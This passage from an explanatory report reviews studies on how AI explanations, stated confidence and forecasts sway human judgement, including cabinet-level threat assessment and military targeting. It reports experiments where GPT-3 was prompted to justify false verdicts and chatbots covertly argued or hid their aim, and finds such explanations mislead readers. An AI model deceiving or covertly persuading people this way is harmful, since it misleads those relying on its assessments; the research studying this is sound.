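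In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", in explanations of three lengths. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the briefest versions gave only the answer and how sure the model was. Readers' confidence closely followed the stated certainty, and it also rose with length. But the longer explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. On the measure above, they scored 54 percent with long explanations and 57 percent with the briefest versions, a difference small enough to be chance. Both scores were low partly because the researchers had told the models how sure to sound, regardless of their internal probabilities.

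Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at the cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal probability, so that "I am not sure" came with a low probability and "I am sure" with a high one. Both gaps narrowed, but people's own answers to the exam questions were no more accurate. They could see that the model might be wrong but didn't know enough to find a better answer.

The prime minister would gain more from honest wording than these participants did, because she doesn't have to answer straight away. If the model's account began with "I am not sure they will attack", she could wait for the midnight report from the agent in the neighbour's defence ministry. But the wording would help her only if the model's internal probability was a good guide. Researchers can check that on thousands of exam questions, but on far fewer surprise attacks. The 70 percent on the adviser's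 screen may also differ from the internal probability, because it is a figure the model wrote. Steyvers and colleagues cite earlier work in which the confidence models stated was less accurate than their internal probabilities.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why models sound surer than they should. The first is that developers train models on people's preferences between answers, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones. The second is that a model writes one word after another, so once it has given an answer, it continues with text that makes the answer look likely. If the second is correct, a post-hoc explanation would tend to sound confident even when the answer was close to a guess. The study did not test either suggestion, and all three models it used are now old.

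### Arguments for false answers

*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on what happens when a model argues for something false. The researchers collected 23,840 judgements from 1,192 people, who rated either news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, people saw an AI system's verdict and could change their answer. About half of the verdicts were wrong. Some people saw only the verdict, while others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3.

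The researchers produced the deceptive explanations by giving GPT-3 a headline and a wrong verdict, then having it complete a sentence beginning "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because". An adviser who asks a model to "explain why they are going to attack" similarly gives it a conclusion to justify, though without meaning to deceive anyone.

A wrong verdict with no explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. Danry and colleagues suggest this may be because the deceptive ones were more novel or emotional. A simpler reason may be that someone who already thinks a true headline is probably true has little room to raise their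 rating when an honest explanation agrees, but a lot of room to lower it when a deceptive one disagrees.

The results are less certain than the number of judgements suggests. The headlines part of the experiment used only 28 headlines, and the researchers analysed each person's 20 ratings as if they were independent. The trivia part may also contain mistakes. In one example, the researchers count "the black box in a plane is black" as true and an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange.

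Deceptive explanations for false headlines were less convincing when they were logically invalid. An explanation is logically valid if the verdict must be true whenever the explanation is true. "The box is orange" is a valid reason for rejecting "the box is black". "The company has hired more staff" is an invalid reason for believing that it will open a factory, since it might have hired them for something else. Invalid explanations lowered belief in false headlines by 0.35 points compared with valid ones, but made no statistically significant difference with true headlines. Danry and colleagues conclude that teaching people to spot invalid arguments could protect them.

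Being able to spot invalid arguments would help less with an adversary's intentions, because honest explanations of intentions are nearly always invalid too. The neighbour's president may need a success before an election, and the brigades may have brought field hospitals, but neither fact guarantees an attack. A prime minister who rejected every invalid argument would reject accurate assessments along with misleading ones. A model could also make its argument valid by adding a false premise, such as "governments that send field hospitals to a border always attack", but the argument would be no better as evidence.

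Being reflective or wary of AI didn't reliably protect people from being misled. Danry and colleagues gave participants a short test of cognitive reflection, the ability to resist the first answer that comes to mind. People who scored well were not significantly less affected by wrong AI verdicts, with or without explanations. People who trusted AI more were more affected by a wrong verdict alone, but trust made no significant difference to the additional effect of an explanation.

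People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a false headline believed it slightly more after a deceptive explanation. They may have overestimated their knowledge, which the researchers didn't test. Steyvers and colleagues likewise found that people who considered themselves expert in a subject were no better at judging the models' answers. The minister who feels surest about the neighbour may therefore not be the best judge of an AI explanation. Neither study tested people with independently established expertise, such as the ministry's specialist.

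### The number of factual claims

In an experiment on opinions about British policies, AI systems were more persuasive than elite debaters, apparently because they made more factual claims in each conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how far people's agreement with a policy moved on a 100-point scale when they discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader. The AI systems moved people 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public did, and 4.6 points further than the debaters did. The debaters included four world champions, had helped choose the policies and had spent about eight paid hours preparing.

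The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply on average and answered in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI to human reply length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI that beat them. The limit cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. People who talked to the limited AI thought its arguments were weaker and felt they had learned less, but their ratings of its warmth and understanding fell less.

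Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims accounted for 75 percent, so the false ones seem to have helped too. People were very poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relationship with whether people thought the persuader had made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

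The researchers didn't vary the number of claims separately from length and speed, so this part of the evidence is correlational. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested this more directly in conversations where an AI argued against people's conspiracy beliefs. The effect was much weaker when the AI had to avoid evidence and reasoned counterarguments, but roughly halving the length of its messages made no detectable difference. Length may therefore matter mostly because longer text usually has room for more reasons. Evidence also mattered in experiments on elections. According to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), chatbots told not to use facts were far less persuasive, though the factual claims that persuaded people were not always true.

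A long list of facts can look like strong evidence for an attack even if every item on it is just as common before a military exercise. A longer list is also more likely to contain an error. If each claim independently has a 95 percent chance of being accurate, an account with 12 claims has a 54 percent chance of containing no errors, and one with 37 claims has a 15 percent chance. The prime minister would probably find the longer account more convincing, even though the staff would have about three times as many claims to check before six in the morning.

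Persuasive style seems to matter less than content. Marusich and colleagues, for instance, found that giving explanations a more persuasive tone did not change the accuracy of people's decisions.

### An adviser people consult openly

An argument has much more effect when people are attending to it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

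Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that earlier experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't make its users sit through an open argument. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, also argues that the large effects found in experiments have not appeared in the real world. These points are less reassuring about a cabinet than about voters, because voters can ignore a chatbot's politics, while a cabinet has asked for an assessment and is waiting to read it. The open conversation is the closer comparison to the cabinet's situation, although the chatbot in that experiment was trying to change people's minds, and the adviser's model may only be answering a question.

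A neutral request to a model could produce a very persuasive explanation. In *Just the Facts*, an AI that simply provided relevant facts and counterarguments, without being told to persuade, reduced conspiracy beliefs about as much as one that was told to persuade.

People are also more easily persuaded by a source they believe to be neutral. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic belief with ChatGPT. Some first read that ChatGPT was biased against their political party, and the strongest version of this message reduced persuasion by 28 percent. People who read it wrote more and argued back more. But ChatGPT was arguing against beliefs that most economists consider mistaken, so the warning left more people holding them. Telling ministers that an AI is biased might protect them from a bad assessment,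 but it might also make them reject a good one.

Knowing that a source is an AI does not by itself make people more cautious. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. It moved their opinions by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale when unlabelled and by 13.1 points when labelled as AI. Nearly everyone realised it was an AI even without the label. The shift fell to 6.3 points when people also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it had to defend and the order to hide its aim.

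A cabinet could print the adviser's exact question above the model's answer. Ministers should be much more cautious about an answer to "Explain why they are going to attack" than about an answer to "What will they do, and what would suggest otherwise?"

This may not work as well as it did in the experiment, where people learned that a campaign was behind the chatbot and that it was hiding its purpose. In *Just the Facts*, simply telling people that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a general warning before the conversation did help. The studies differed in their topics and what they told people, so it is hard to say which part of a warning matters.

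### Opinions and forecasts

Most of these persuasion experiments measured agreement with a policy, so a 13-point rise in agreement can't be read as a 13-point rise in the probability people assign to an attack. An argument can increase someone's support for a policy by changing their priorities, which would give them no reason to change a forecast. Judging whether a headline is true is closer to forecasting, but the headline's truth is already settled and can be looked up, while the neighbour's president may not have decided yet whether to attack.

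If explanations change forecasts, even a small effect could matter. In the earlier example where a surprise attack would be a catastrophe, the prime minister's decision threshold was 0.25 and her belief was 0.20, so an increase of just over 0.05 would have led her to attack. The same increase would not change the decision of a leader whose belief was far from the threshold.

Most participants were also recruited online, as in the experiments on right and wrong answers. Officials usually know more about their subject, and that knowledge may help a little. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments on British policy issues, the AI's advantage over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. But both groups were members of the public, and none of these studies tested intelligence analysts or ministers.

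The effects fade over time. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the election experiments that Vanguard describes, a third to a half of the effect remained after a month. A cabinet that reads an explanation at night and meets the next morning would probably decide before the effect had faded much.

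## Forecasting world events with an AI assistant

In forecasting tournaments, people estimate the probability of future events, such as Ukraine holding a presidential election before it reaches a ceasefire with Russia. The organisers score the estimates once the outcomes are known. Many questions depend on what a government or armed group will choose to do, so forecasting is closer to intention assessment than any other task that researchers can score, although usually nobody is trying to mislead the forecasters.

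### A careful assistant and an overconfident one

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports a study from November 2023 in which 991 people forecast six quantities about five weeks ahead. Two concerned world affairs: how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe across the Mediterranean in December, and the rouble's exchange rate. The others were a share index, the number of commercial flights, the number of new AI papers, and the computing power of the Bitcoin network.

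Everyone had to consult a chatbot at least once. One group used GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading model, with instructions to behave like a "superforecaster", the psychologist Philip Tetlock's name for the few people who predict world events unusually well. The instructions told it to start from how often similar things had happened, give the best arguments for and against its estimate, and say how uncertain it was. A second group used the same model with instructions to be overconfident and to neglect base rates. The control group used a weaker model that gave no forecasts. The table shows the errors, in units of the control group's spread on each question (lower is better):

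| | Control | Careful assistant | Overconfident assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average person's error** | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| **The same, without the Bitcoin question** | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| **Error of the group's median forecast** | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| **The same, without the Bitcoin question** | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

The careful assistant reduced people's errors by 24 percent and the overconfident one by 28 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. But when the researchers asked the assistants the six questions directly, the careful one was closer to the truth on every question. It overestimated Mediterranean arrivals by 20 percent, while the overconfident assistant overestimated them by 471 percent.

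Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that people benefited from the conversation itself, because a model that discussed numbers and uncertainty made them think harder. But the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out that the experiment doesn't isolate the mechanism. No group saw the AI's forecasts without its reasons, so the explanations may have helped, had no effect or done harm. There was also no group that worked without AI.

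The Bitcoin question explains much of the surprising result. The correct answer was extremely large, and many people guessed far too low, some perhaps because they confused the network's computing power with the price of a bitcoin. The median answer among users of the overconfident assistant was about 100,000 times higher, which happened to be closer. Without that question, the careful assistant reduced errors by 41 percent and the overconfident one by 29 percent. The researchers hadn't planned to leave the question out, so this comparison is less reliable than the main one.

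The overconfident assistant was little use on the two questions about world affairs. The careful assistant cut the average error on Mediterranean arrivals from 0.71 to 0.34, but the overconfident one only cut it to 0.68. On the rouble, the error was 0.67 in the control group, 0.54 with the careful assistant and 0.78 with the overconfident one. Neither question was about an adversary's intentions.

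### Copying, checking and arguing

How people use an AI forecaster may matter more than whether they have one. For *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) ran a pilot study with 78 people in teams of three, some with an AI model and some without. They forecast live questions, some about international relations, from Polymarket, a market where people bet real money on events. Ming multiplied the Brier scores by 100, so always answering 50 percent would score 25 (lower is better). People without AI scored 14.7, while the models on their own averaged 5.5.

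Ming then sorted the AI users by how they had used the model. The 24 who mostly took over its answer scored 10.4. Nine used it to check a guess they had already made, and scored 31.7, worse than if they had answered 50 percent every time. Another nine reasoned back and forth with it and scored 3.8. The average across all 42 was about 13.5, which on its own would have suggested that AI made little difference.

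The nine who checked their guesses resemble a minister who types in a theory about a neighbouring country and asks whether it is plausible. Ming's notes suggest that the model reinforced their first view when it could have challenged it. A separate group of 30 used a weak model that asked them questions without giving its own answers. A somewhat larger share of them reasoned productively (30 percent, compared with 21 percent), but those inclined to copy did no better than people without AI, and users rated the experience 1 or 2 out of 10.

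These results are fragile. The people who argued with the model were also more curious and intellectually humble, and these traits may explain their success better than their method does. The market's score of 3.5 was slightly better than theirs, although Ming writes that they matched or beat it. Ming also excluded one participant for a negative Brier score, which is impossible and suggests a mistake in the data.

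### When everyone asks the same model

Averaging many people's forecasts works because their separate mistakes partly cancel out. Schoenegger and colleagues' table shows how an assistant can interfere with this. Without the Bitcoin question, the overconfident assistant made the average person more accurate but made the group's median forecast worse (0.28 compared with 0.15). The careful assistant did not make the median worse. The overconfident assistant's own forecasts were too high on every question, so it probably prevented some wild guesses while pushing everyone in the same direction. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) cites earlier work in which AI advice also helped individuals but harmed the crowd's forecasts.

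Consulting several companies' models may not restore much variety. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 settled questions from the forecasting website Metaculus to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. For n equally accurate forecasters whose errors have variance σ² and correlation r, the average forecast has

error variance = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n

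Averaging the forecasts of three models whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 removes about 15 percent of the error variance, compared with 67 percent for three independent forecasters. The correlation overstates how similarly the models reason, since some events surprise everyone, and two forecasters who answered 50 percent to every question would have perfectly correlated errors however they reasoned. Even so, a second or third model's warning adds little to the first.

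Spiro also looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to people, using 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The Metaculus crowd's forecasts moved towards what the models later predicted, but Spiro could explain this shift by the crowd's movement towards the truth. The study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated, and the second forecast often dated from early 2023, when few people had much experience with such models.

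### How good AI forecasters are now

In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. No AI had won it before. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that humans came third and fourth out of hundreds of entrants. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, likens the Cup to an exhibition match rather than a strict comparison.

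Metaculus also runs a stricter comparison between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The score depends on how much probability each side gave to what happened. On a yes-or-no question, a 0.26-point lead is like giving the true outcome 50.1 percent when the other side gave it 50 percent. In the second quarter of 2025 the lead was 20 points, which is like giving it 61 percent when the other side gave it 50 percent.

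Four of the ten professionals beat every individual AI system, and a team of all 274 systems trailed the professionals by 12 points. The choice of system also matters. ForecastBench, an ongoing test by the Forecasting Research Institute, scores a perfect forecaster at 100 and someone who always says 50 percent at 50. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for general models without special tuning. An adviser who types a question into a general model may therefore get a forecast about as good as a member of the public's. But Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* puts general models only about six months behind the specialised ones.

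The ForecastBench comparison has a weakness that the Metaculus one lacks. The Forecasting Research Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, on different questions, and adjusts statistically for difficulty. The institute accepts in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest in human superforecasters, makes the same objection more strongly in *Not So Fast*.

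### When it is right to follow the AI

If an AI forecasts better than the person using it, that person should usually rely on it more. An experiment that finds explanations increase reliance hasn't found a fault until it also shows that people's forecasts or decisions got worse. With a probability, people can also choose how far to move towards the AI's figure. Let *a* be the AI's typical error, *h* the person's, and *r* the correlation between their errors. If neither is biased in one direction, the most accurate mixture gives the person's own view a weight of

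(a² − r·a·h) ÷ (a² + h² − 2r·a·h)

For example, if the AI's typical error is 0.30, the prime minister's is 0.40 and the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the best weight on her own view is 23 percent. Averaging the two forecasts equally would give a typical error of 0.304, slightly worse than copying the AI. If the correlation were 0.75, the best weight on her own view would be zero, because it would add nothing useful to the AI's forecast.

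Something like this may have happened in Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde's *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), where people and models ranked live crowdfunding projects by how much money they would raise. Human evaluators' rankings correlated with the results at between 0.04 and 0.45, and the best model's at 0.74. Teams of people and AI did no better than that model alone.

An AI forecaster should also be compared with the people who are available to make the forecast. *Tetlock Among the Machines* estimates that an AI can do in half an hour the research that would take its author a week. A cabinet that meets at six in the morning can't wait a week, and most of the officials Friedman surveyed were overconfident. On a routine question, such as whether a neighbouring country's parliament will pass a budget this month, the prime minister would probably do well to use the estimate of an AI forecaster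 with a proven record.

The AI earns this deference through its record, which consists of probabilities, and Metaculus doesn't score the reasons behind them. A forecaster with the same record that gave only a number would deserve to be followed just as much, although Hindustan Times calls an AI's ability to explain itself useful for persuading decision-makers to take its forecasts seriously. The reasons can still help the prime minister decide how much weight to give her own view. If her staff know that the brigades have no bridging equipment and the AI never mentions this in its explanation, they may have information the AI lacked.

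Harford sees a drawback in handing forecasting to an AI, even if its forecasts are accurate, because experts and decision-makers learn from working through possible futures together. A cabinet that received only the forecast would miss that practice.

### Why a good record doesn't settle a single crisis

An AI forecaster can fail to predict a war and still have an excellent average score. If its average Brier score is 0.090 on 99 ordinary questions, and it gives a 5 percent probability to a surprise attack that then happens, its average rises only to 0.098, so someone choosing an AI system by its score would hardly notice the miss.

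Scoring the crises separately would help if there were enough of them. If an AI gave ten warnings, each putting the chance of attack at 70 percent, and seven attacks came, its calibration would look perfect. But a system whose warnings came true only half the time would have a 17 percent chance of getting at least seven of the ten right.

A forecaster that relies on past frequencies can also go wrong when conditions change. Astral Codex Ten reports that leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In 2026 they gave AI a 5 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, that year, and AI solved one. A single miss proves little, because a 5 percent event should happen one time in twenty, but repeated errors in the same direction are more worrying. A new leader or weapon could similarly make a neighbour's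 past behaviour a poor guide. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) describes tests in which models changed their forecasts too little, and inconsistently, as new evidence arrived.

The prime minister also needs to know what the neighbour will do if she calls up the reserves, but tournaments seldom include conditional questions like this. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on them, and experts there thought the systems were still behind the best humans. Even a correct answer could mislead her, because governments tend to mobilise when an attack is already likely, so attacks may follow mobilisations more often even if mobilisations don't cause them. The institute is studying cause and effect with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision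 and see what follows.

A rival can also act to defeat the forecast. Suppose a pattern of troop movements has preceded an attack in 50 of 1,000 cases, and an AI correctly gives it a 5 percent probability. Another 150 attackers used patterns that the AI would have flagged. If future attackers can consult the same AI, they can test their plans on it and choose the pattern it rates as low risk. If all 200 do so, and the 950 movements without an attack stay the same, about 17 percent of such movements (200 of 1,150) will precede an attack, but the AI will still estimate 5 percent.

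## Experiments with soldiers and cadets on identifying and striking targets

Armed forces already use AI systems to help identify targets, and several research teams have tested how soldiers, cadets and civilians respond to advice from such systems. Participants had to identify an object or decide whether to strike it. None had to predict an adversary's next move, and in most of the experiments the AI gave an answer without reasons. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about how explanations affect judgements of intentions. They are more useful for learning whether people with military training defer to an AI or resist it, which experiments with students and online volunteers left open.

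### Friend or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used features such as the wings and tail to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they identified ten more aircraft, with some features hidden and only seven or ten seconds for each. In most of these rounds, an adviser then gave its own answer, and participants could change theirs. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it was well tested or still in testing, and whether it was right.

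Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice, and did so more often when the adviser was well tested. The predicted chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for people with a moderate amount and 16 percent for people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

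Changing an answer to follow correct advice isn't automation bias, so the curve doesn't show who used the AI well. The average participant had identified only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to want help. The fall at the top of the curve is also based on few people, since three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on the 0-to-1 scale of AI background.

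Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The figures are percentages:

| | West Point cadets | Young civilians |
|---|---|---|
| **Practice aircraft identified correctly** | 77 | 52 |
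| **Answers changed after advice** | 6.5 | 11.6 |
| **Changed after advice from a well-tested adviser** | 8.5 | 11.7 |
| **Changed after advice from an adviser still in testing** | 4.6 | 11.4 |
| **"Automation bias": followed wrong AI advice** | 3.9 | 9.0 |
| **"Algorithm aversion": rejected right AI advice** | 44.4 | 45.1 |

The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the civilians. (The paper's summary tables give higher rates, 14 and 23 percent, without explaining the difference, but the ratio is similar.) Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to the cadets, but they followed well-tested advisers nearly twice as often as untested ones. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and a tested system probably does deserve more trust outside the experiment. But the researchers decided at random whether each adviser was right,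 so the cadets could not use the description to judge whose advice was more reliable.

The last two rows come from the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against a guide to the aircraft. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the AI was wrong in these rounds, cadets followed it 8.3 percent of the time and civilians 18.2 percent, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. These rates are about double those in the table, which seem to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the AI was right.

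If so, the figures for algorithm aversion can't count only refusals of correct recommendations. The AI was right in about half the rounds, so a rate of 44 percent would mean that cadets refused nearly nine in ten of its correct recommendations. The figures probably also include rounds in which the AI confirmed what the person had already said. A cadet who correctly identified an aircraft, saw the AI agree and kept the same answer would then count as averse to algorithms. The figures therefore don't show how often people refused a correction they needed, or whether aversion is the more common mistake.

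Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training in AI and in high-stakes decisions may explain why cadets resisted wrong advice, though they accept that they can't prove it. Timing could also explain the difference, because the civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, after AI had become much more familiar. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology, and that the average person's knowledge of AI has changed little. The civilians also came from nine countries, and the cadets from a single academy. After the researchers controlled for which group people belonged to, background in AI made no significant difference to how often they followed wrong advice. That counts against AI training as the explanation, although a model designed to detect a steady rise or fall could miss a curve like the one in the earlier study.

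### Random advice about whom to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which people deferred to an AI far more. In each of twelve rounds, participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, every one marked with a symbol for enemy fighters or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which it had carried. A robot that had introduced itself as fallible agreed or disagreed with them at random. Participants could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

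The first experiment tested 135 people from a university sample, and the second tested 423 people online. When the robot disagreed with them, participants reversed their answers 58.3 percent of the time in the first experiment and 67.3 percent in the second. Their first answers were right 72.1 and 65.0 percent of the time, but after the robot disagreed, accuracy fell to 53.8 and 41.3 percent. Making the robot less humanlike changed little. In the second experiment, participants reversed 65.1 percent of their answers even when a plain machine displayed its answer in a text box.

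The robot's agreement was also worthless as evidence, yet people who kept their answer after it agreed became about 16 percentage points more confident.

In hindsight, people relied on the robot far too much, but switching their answers could be reasonable given what they believed. Someone who is 55 percent sure of an answer, and thinks the robot is right 70 percent of the time, should be only 34 percent sure after it disagrees. Participants in the second experiment did rate the robot as better at the task than themselves. They were wrong to think it reliable, but they never learned which answers were right, so they had little chance to find out. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that a partner that disagreed half the time might have made them suspicious, but it generally didn't.

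### Hostile intent in a video

In the only one of these experiments that asked people to judge hostile intent, the AI had no detectable effect. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and their co-authors asked 81 Australian officer cadets to imagine themselves as gunners protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. Each cadet watched twelve clips, about 20 seconds long, in which a stranger appeared near those colleagues. The cadets' orders were to fire only after a "positive identification of hostile intent". Some clips had labels that imitated those of object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong.

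Neither correct nor incorrect labels had a statistically significant effect on how often the cadets made the right decision. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets relied on what they saw, perhaps because the instructions had warned them that labels could be wrong. But the cadets often misjudged what they saw. In one series of clips they made many more mistakes when the stranger held a camera than a rifle, so a correct label could have prevented some errors. The experiment was also small, and its estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

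The cadets could see hostile intent in these clips, such as when a stranger aimed a rifle at their colleagues. The labels only identified objects, so the cadets had to judge for themselves what the person meant to do. An AI explanation of the neighbour's plans already includes that judgement, and the prime minister has no clip to compare it with.

### A replica targeting system

For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a close replica of an AI system that a military uses to select targets and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, they planned to have participants assess intelligence about a target that came from either an AI or human analysts,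 and to see which source participants deferred to more.

Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage to civilians and their property. This difference disappeared when participants had more detailed information.

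The paper's abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes the additional information as "explainable AI" features. A reader's comment there mentions three items of source data for each strike in the second experiment. If that is right, the display gave participants new evidence about the target as well as an account of the AI's reasoning. That would make it more like the links to sources in Kim and colleagues' experiment than the page of reasons on the adviser's screen. If the first experiment had no such data, separate groups saw the two displays, so other differences between the experiments could explain part of the change.

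Real targeting systems may explain less than the systems in these experiments. RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* notes that Habsora, an Israeli targeting system, reportedly gives no detailed reasons for the targets it selects, and argues that this is unlikely to ease commanders' worries about relying on it.

A constant, modest distrust of AI could produce the larger gap seen when civilians were at risk, even if distrust does not grow with the stakes. Suppose an officer thinks a target is 85 percent likely to be genuine if human analysts identified it and 75 percent likely if an AI did. For a strike that threatens few civilians, the officer might require a probability of 60 percent and would approve the strike in either case. With many civilians nearby, the officer might require 80 percent and approve the strike only if human analysts had identified the target, despite trusting the AI as much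 as before.

### More agreement or better judgement?

Shereshevsky reports how often people approved strikes, which alone isn't enough to tell whether their judgement improved. The detailed display may have encouraged more thoughtful evaluation of the AI's recommendations, as the abstract says.

Suppose an AI recommends 100 strikes, and 80 of the targets are genuine. Without source data, officers approve 60 percent of the recommendations, whether the target is genuine or not. The table compares two possible effects of adding the data:

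| | Genuine targets approved | Mistaken targets approved | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No source data** | 48 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 60 |
| **Data only persuades** | 60 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 75 |
| **Data helps officers judge** | 64 of 80 | 11 of 20 | 75 |

Approval rises by the same amount in the last two rows, but in one the officers approve three more mistaken strikes than before, and in the other one fewer. To tell these two cases apart, an experiment would need to include recommendations that the researchers know to be wrong.

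An officer deciding on a strike must judge whether the target is genuine and whether destroying it is worth the expected harm to civilians. Two officers could agree that a target is genuine and still disagree about whether to strike it. More detail might help an officer identify the target without helping them weigh the harm to civilians.

If the AI is as accurate as the officers, removing the gap in trust could be an improvement, because rejecting correct information can also kill people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their system's correct identification. But if the AI makes more mistakes than human analysts, people are right to trust it less, and a display that makes them trust both equally leaves them worse off.

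The number of recommendations matters too. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human process that finds a hundred targets a year and an AI system that produces fifty a day. At the AI system's rate, approving one more mistaken recommendation in every hundred would add an unjustified strike every two days.

Shereshevsky also reports no evidence of automation bias. Participants didn't defer to the AI more than to human officers, although many legal scholars had expected them to. That comparison doesn't rule out overreliance on the AI. If officers approved 70 percent of mistaken strikes recommended by humans and 60 percent of those recommended by an AI, they would defer less to the AI but still rely far too much on both.

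Adding explanations to a targeting display may not solve this. Kahn and colleagues, citing a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, say the best protection is a design that makes people engage critically with the AI's output and verify it independently. They add that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

### Why the results disagree

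Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers counted:

| | Who took part | Could they check the AI? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Kahn and colleagues** | 236 cadets and 702 young civilians | Yes, in the easier rounds | Cadets followed wrong advice 8.3 percent of the time, civilians 18.2 percent |
| **Holbrook and colleagues** | 558 people from a university sample and online | No | People reversed 58 to 67 percent of answers when a random adviser disagreed |
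| **Dobos and colleagues** | 81 officer cadets | Yes, by watching the clip | Labels had no detectable effect |
| ***Black Box Warfare*** | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Better with detailed information | People approved more strikes on human intelligence, until they had more detail |

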